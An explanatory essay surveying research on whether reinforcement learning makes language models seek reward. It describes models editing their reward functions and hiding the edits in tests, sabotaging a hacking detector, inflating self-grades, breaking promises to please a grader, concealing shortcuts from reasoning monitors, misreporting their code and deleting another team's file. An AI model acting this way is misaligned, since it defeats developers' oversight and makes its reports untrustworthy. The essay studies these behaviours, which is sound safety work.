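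Byrnes also argues that a model that has only learned to predict human text behaves like the people who wrote it, without needing any desire to imitate them, because it produces what it expects to read. He therefore counts a chatbot's apparent kindness as some evidence that the kindness is real. But he expects the influence of human text to fade as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) predicts that failures caused by badly specified rewards will return in future agents, because designers write reward functions in code rather than natural language.

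Learning from text also undermines part of Turner's original argument. In 2022, Turner considered whether a robot might think early in training that putting rubbish away would bring reward, so that learning would reinforce the thought. Turner answered that the robot might just as well think about turning the wall blue. In 2025, Turner conceded that this answer does not hold for language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins and so can think about getting it from the start. Blocking gives them less protection for the same reason.

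Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022, and gives two further reasons. Language models have been trained on many stories in which clever AIs pursue reward, and might imitate them. They also follow instructions well, so a developer could probably make one prioritise reward by telling it to. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimiser unless someone deliberately tries to make one.

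Training could also favour motives other than reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Fitness-Seekers* that anyone who finds reward-seeking AIs plausible should take several similar motives just as seriously, and that these carry different risks. An experiment that finds no desire for reward would not rule out these other motives.

A model's written reasoning may not settle which motive it has. Turner lists four possible explanations for a model writing that it should do something "to get higher reward". The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a phrase it has read about AIs, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake.

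Turner has therefore specified what result would refute the prediction. Given a clear choice, a model would have to prefer reward without task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. This behaviour would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so. For a second, stricter prediction, the behaviour would also have to appear in a model that had not been trained on any text about AI, or other credible evidence would have to show that the model was not just acting out a stereotype.

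## Evidence from language models trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers have designed few experiments on language models with Turner's prediction in mind. Most experiments count how often a model cheats, which doesn't show whether the model has picked up a trick or is trying to get reward. The evidence a result provides about motive depends on whether the experiment allowed the model to exploit a badly written task, interfere with the scoring, or choose between reward and something else.

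### A curriculum that ends at the reward function

The best-known early test of tampering is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They built a series of tasks that a model could game in increasingly serious ways. In an early task, the model could earn reward by agreeing with the user's political views. In a later one, it could edit a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. After training a model on these tasks, they placed it in a new environment where it could edit both the code that calculated its own reward and the tests that would reveal any change to that code.

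The trained model changed its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those, it also hid the change by editing the tests. A model trained only to be helpful made no such changes in 100,000 trials. When the researchers retrained a model not to game the early tasks, tampering became rarer but did not disappear.

The 45 edits are clear cases of reward-function tampering. Anthropic presents the experiment as a controlled demonstration of how gaming could in principle develop into something worse, and the curriculum deliberately rewarded gaming at every stage. Turner, who gives the count as 8, cites the result as evidence for the opposite view, because the model almost never edited its reward function even though the function was obviously editable.

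The low count was measured before the model had been rewarded for any tampering. In Prime Intellect's word experiment, "Tuesday" was about equally rare before training, appearing in 0.16% of stories, but after a hundred steps of training that rewarded the word, it appeared in nearly half. That model was much smaller and the behaviour much simpler, but the result shows why a low initial rate is weak evidence about what further training would do.

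### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

Denison and colleagues invented their tasks, but Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used programming tasks from the company's real training runs, choosing ones they knew a model could cheat on. One cheat was to make the test program exit early with the code that signals success. The researchers first gave the model information about the cheats, in one version by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents that described them. They then trained the model on the tasks by reinforcement learning, and it learned to cheat.

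They also ran six evaluations of other bad behaviour, and scores on all six got worse at about the point where successful cheating passed 2% of episodes. Scores did not worsen in a comparison run on the same tasks in which cheating earned no reward. In one evaluation, the researchers asked the model to help write code for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent.

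One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear. So the wider misbehaviour depended on whether the model had learned to regard cheating as forbidden, as well as on the cheating itself.

A program that exits early sends a false test result to the reward function, so this cheat counts as input tampering. In practice, though, models use it much as they use hardcoded answers, which are a form of gaming. The evaluations provide little evidence about whether the model wants reward. Sabotaging a cheating detector might protect future rewards, but the model also became more willing to cooperate with malicious users, which brought it no reward. The tendency that spread from the training tasks was broader than reward-seeking, and perhaps something else entirely.

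### Models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) handed a model direct control of its reward. The model answered a question and then gave its own answer a grade between 0 and 1. There were three conditions:

- In *Selfgrade*, the grade was the reward.
- In *Honest*, the model also graded itself, but the reward came from an external measure of quality.
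- In *Control*, the model gave no grade, and the reward came from the same external measure.

Africa and Ting first prove that an agent should always take the top grade if it can. If honest work earns at most r per step and manipulation earns 1, an optimal agent loses at least 1 − r in reward whenever it does honest work instead, whatever the discount factor. The workroom robot with a low γ kept cleaning because the switch gave its reward only later, but a self-assigned grade gives its reward immediately, so short-sightedness doesn't protect against manipulation.

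Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were trained with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on each of three tasks. On summarisation, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95, while its score on the external measure was about 0.05. In the Control condition, its reward and external score were both about 0.20.

The reward explains only part of the grade inflation. On summaries, the grade exceeded the external score by about 0.92 under Selfgrade, but also by 0.55 under Honest, where a high grade brought no reward. The difference, roughly 0.37, is the effect of control over the reward. The external score counts words shared with a reference summary, so it may underrate decent summaries. Inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, when the model classified film reviews as positive or negative. Under Selfgrade, Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades,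 so a model can cheat and learn the task at the same time.

This is wireheading, because the model sets its own reward signal. But the model did not have to find the signal or break into anything. REINFORCE makes whatever text comes before a high reward more likely, so a habit of writing high grades is enough to explain the result. To test whether the trained models had learned to pursue reward, the researchers could have changed what the grade did and checked whether the models still inflated it.

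### Contrasting beliefs about the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, ran a test of this kind in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its *grader* (the process that scores its output) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that simply does what the developers want, and more training on well-graded tasks cannot separate the two because both get full marks.

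Their solution is to change what the model believes. They teach one copy of the model that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that users prefer the alternative, and they teach a second copy the reverse. The choice between the styles has no right answer. An example is whether to build a list with a compact expression (a "comprehension") or an explicit loop.

| What drives the model's choice | Copy 1: grader wants comprehensions, users want loops | Copy 2: grader wants loops, users want comprehensions |
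|---|---|---|
| What the grader rewards | Comprehensions | Loops |
| What users want | Loops | Comprehensions |
| Habit | Same style as before | Same style as before |

Højmark and colleagues could have put these claims in the prompt, but models tend to notice this. One wrote that it should side with users because graders would reward that. Another, gpt-5.5, treated the conflict as a test and chose the users' style. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each copy on about 9,000 invented documents, including training manuals, meeting transcripts and company style guides. The documents describe what each party rewards or prefers, but never a model acting on that information, since the copies might then just imitate that behavior.

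Teaching a model about only one party did not work. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support European law, and started to write comprehensions. Setting two parties directly against each other removes this ambiguity.

The measure is the difference in behaviour between the two copies. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the gap is

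R(grader wants them, users do not) − R(users want them, grader does not)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers convert each share p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), before subtracting, because a share already close to 0 or 1 can't move much further in that direction.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method always identified the party that each version was trained to please. The grader-pleasing version, for instance, had a gap of 81 percentage points when the grader's taste conflicted with the users'. The results were weakest for the user-pleasing version, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers blame its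 training, since the original model already favoured the grader and the user-pleasing version learned its habit least well. That is plausible, but the comparison between grader and users is one of the most important, so a change in a gap is more trustworthy than its absolute size.

### What changed during o3's training

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that was aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of coding style (of three), pair of parties (from four), and direction. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

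On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew over the run, whichever party the grader conflicted with. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. So the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents about what people want. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task about promises, but results were mixed on two of the other sets.

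The promise task also let the researchers study a choice with more at stake than coding style. A supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

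| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so the belief that finishing is rewarded had little effect on its behaviour. The change came from the belief that honesty is rewarded, even though the model had read in the same documents that the leadership wanted the job finished. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, produced the same pattern.

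In one transcript, chosen by the researchers as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs unit tests and would fail an honest answer. It promised not to use the tool, then used it. Reasoning about the grader was common on the tests for reward-seeking, where two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

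A fixed habit cannot explain why two copies of one checkpoint behaved so differently after learning different facts about the grader. The study is therefore stronger evidence about motive than any count of cheating. It shows that, on these tasks, the model pursued the grader's approval over what the developers wanted. It does not show whether the model values approval for its own sake. As OpenAI points out, a reward-seeker may seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

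The study is also limited to one training run, mostly short tasks, and checkpoints that OpenAI never released. The researchers had to adjust the documents many times before the method worked, so a null result in a new model could mean either that the model is not a reward-seeker or that the documents failed. Later checkpoints might also absorb documents better, or remember them more often because they reason for longer, but Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations like these and found that none accounted for the trend.

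They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks until they learned to edit the files containing the tests. This is tampering, which the documents never mentioned. Even so, on short Python problems the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. Learning to edit test files would not by itself explain why a model changes its coding style to suit the grader, so the training seems to have taught something more general, though much more strongly in gpt-oss-120b than in Kimi K2.5.

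### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to produce more tracking of the grader, since this strategy works on almost any task. Varied training could strengthen this effect, because a narrow trick earns reward on only some of the tasks.

An equation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which borrows from population genetics, makes the argument more exact. Under GRPO, a behaviour that appears in a fraction p of a model's attempts and has a mean advantage Ā (its average score relative to its group) gains

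Δθ = κη × p × Ā

in log-weight with each batch, where κη is a single constant for the training recipe. A behaviour therefore spreads quickly if it is already common or if it earns much more than the alternatives. One that appears in 2% of attempts with an advantage of 3 gains slightly more per batch than one that appears in half of them with an advantage of 0.1 (0.06 against 0.05, in units of κη). Beam's developers fitted the constant to one run and predicted the reward gains of training from the model as it stood beforehand. They found that behaviours present before reinforcement learning are a useful guide to those present afterwards, but that their frequency can change dramatically.

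Suppose that training lasts for 100 batches. If they all come from one task, a trick that works only on that task and a general tendency to work out what the grader wants can both become more common in every batch. If the batches are spread evenly over ten tasks, each with its own trick, every trick gains in only 10 batches, while the general tendency still gains in all 100. With equal starting frequencies and advantages, the general tendency gains at least ten times as much as any one trick. Its lead then widens because a more common behaviour grows faster.

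Training on varied tasks favours reward-seeking over narrow tricks because reward-seeking works on all of the tasks. It also favours being good at the tasks and caring about doing them properly, for the same reason. Reward-seeking earns more reward than honest work only where the graders are flawed.

### A penalty on the wrong text

A penalty on cheating can itself be misspecified. Suppose a developer wants to penalise a model for taking shortcuts but mistakenly applies the penalty to its written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, as intended, or by taking them without writing about them.

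In a hypothetical example, the model might at first take shortcuts on 40 of 100 tasks and openly discuss 30 of them in its reasoning. After training, it might take 38 and discuss 8. Anyone monitoring the run by reading the model's reasoning would think shortcuts had fallen by almost three quarters, when they had only fallen from 40 to 38.

Reasoning that mentions a shortcut loses reward, so training makes such reasoning rarer. The model need not intend to hide its behaviour, and this would not be tampering. In the MONA loan experiment, the monitor likewise found almost nothing to penalise while the model conveyed nationality through its tone, though the penalty made little difference there. The case also fits Byrnes's argument that penalising detected misbehaviour in effect penalises getting caught, although Byrnes was concerned with much more serious behaviour than shortcuts.

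### The newest models cheat less

In early December 2026, news reports said that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely cheat. The reports drew on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in them. The tracker measures reward hacking as the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also gives the result for Gemini 3.8 Flash and reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

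| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The measure combines several kinds of behaviour. According to Faisal, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, which was careless or worse but did not involve tampering with a reward.

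Earlier, in July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute had caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them denied it when asked. Højmark and colleagues recount that in June the evaluation group METR recorded its highest cheating rate yet for a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests are too different to show how large the decline was, but a fall to about 1% on any broad test is a real improvement in behaviour, and users of these agents will get fewer faked results.

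A fall in cheating is weaker evidence about a model's motive. Developers may have repaired the flawed training tasks so that cheating no longer earned reward, or penalised cheating until it became rare. After either change, a model that cares about the task would cheat less, but so would a model that cares about the grader's approval and now expects cheating to lose it. A model might also cheat less because it recognises the test.

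Claude Fable 5.2 provides some evidence of the last possibility. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) used an environment designed to elicit cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line to the prompt stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

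The model may have taken the added line to mean that cheating was unwelcome as well as that someone was watching, and peralice, who spent only a couple of days on the work, calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated on almost none of the other environments, but peralice also found a problem that a simple count of cheating would miss. In several runs that an automated judge had marked as cheating, the model's account of its solution sounded innocent but was false, because the numbers it described were not the ones in its code.

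Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable at judging these cases. Efroni therefore plants known exploits in the tasks so that a program can detect their use. This gives a trustworthy count of how often models use the planted exploits, but a model may still find others.

A low rate of cheating may also hold only under the conditions of the test. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of earlier submissions. When the record was empty, 33% cheated in the first round after learning that any work that passed the visible tests would count. Once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, including agents of a kind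 that rarely cheated alone. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

These agents may have inferred from the record what the grader accepts, which would be reward-seeking in Højmark and colleagues' sense. Or they may have copied a colleague's work, as agents in a team usually should. Most of them also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which a pure reward-seeker would have little reason to do.

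A model's internal activity can reveal awareness of a grader even when the model does not visibly cheat. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although it did not mention a grader and the prompt did not refer to grading. Anthropic's researchers also found that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so part of its success in training depended on that representation. A model can rely on such a representation and still rarely cheat, because it can use what it knows about the grader to produce the work that the grader was meant to reward.

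### Whether Turner's prediction has failed

None of these results meets the conditions Turner set for being wrong. Those conditions include both that a model prefers reward over task completion in more than 70% of choices and that it tries to influence the reward signal itself.

The late o3 checkpoint comes closest to showing a reward-seeking motive. It broke its promise 87% of the time in one condition, although OpenAI had not deliberately trained it to seek reward. But breaking the promise also completed the task, so the model never had to choose between reward and the task. In the coding-style tests, both styles completed the task. The model also didn't tamper with the scoring in these tests and only produced what it thought would score well.

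Redwood's cheating models provide the closest evidence of tampering, since they rewrote the tests that determined their reward. Højmark and colleagues then showed that the gpt-oss version followed the coding style the grader preferred. But these were separate measurements, and neither gave the model the alternative of finishing the task for no reward. Denison and colleagues' model tampered in an environment where it had not been trained, but at a rate of 0.14%, and only after a curriculum that had rewarded it for gaming.

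A direct test would give a model, on many kinds of task, a choice between finishing a job that nobody scores and setting its own score while leaving the job undone. To check that the model was following reward, researchers could give two copies of it opposite beliefs about which choice the grader counts, as Højmark and colleagues did. To refute Turner's stricter prediction, they would also have to rule out that the model was acting out a stereotype, since o3 and the other models were all trained on a lot of text about AIs that seek reward.
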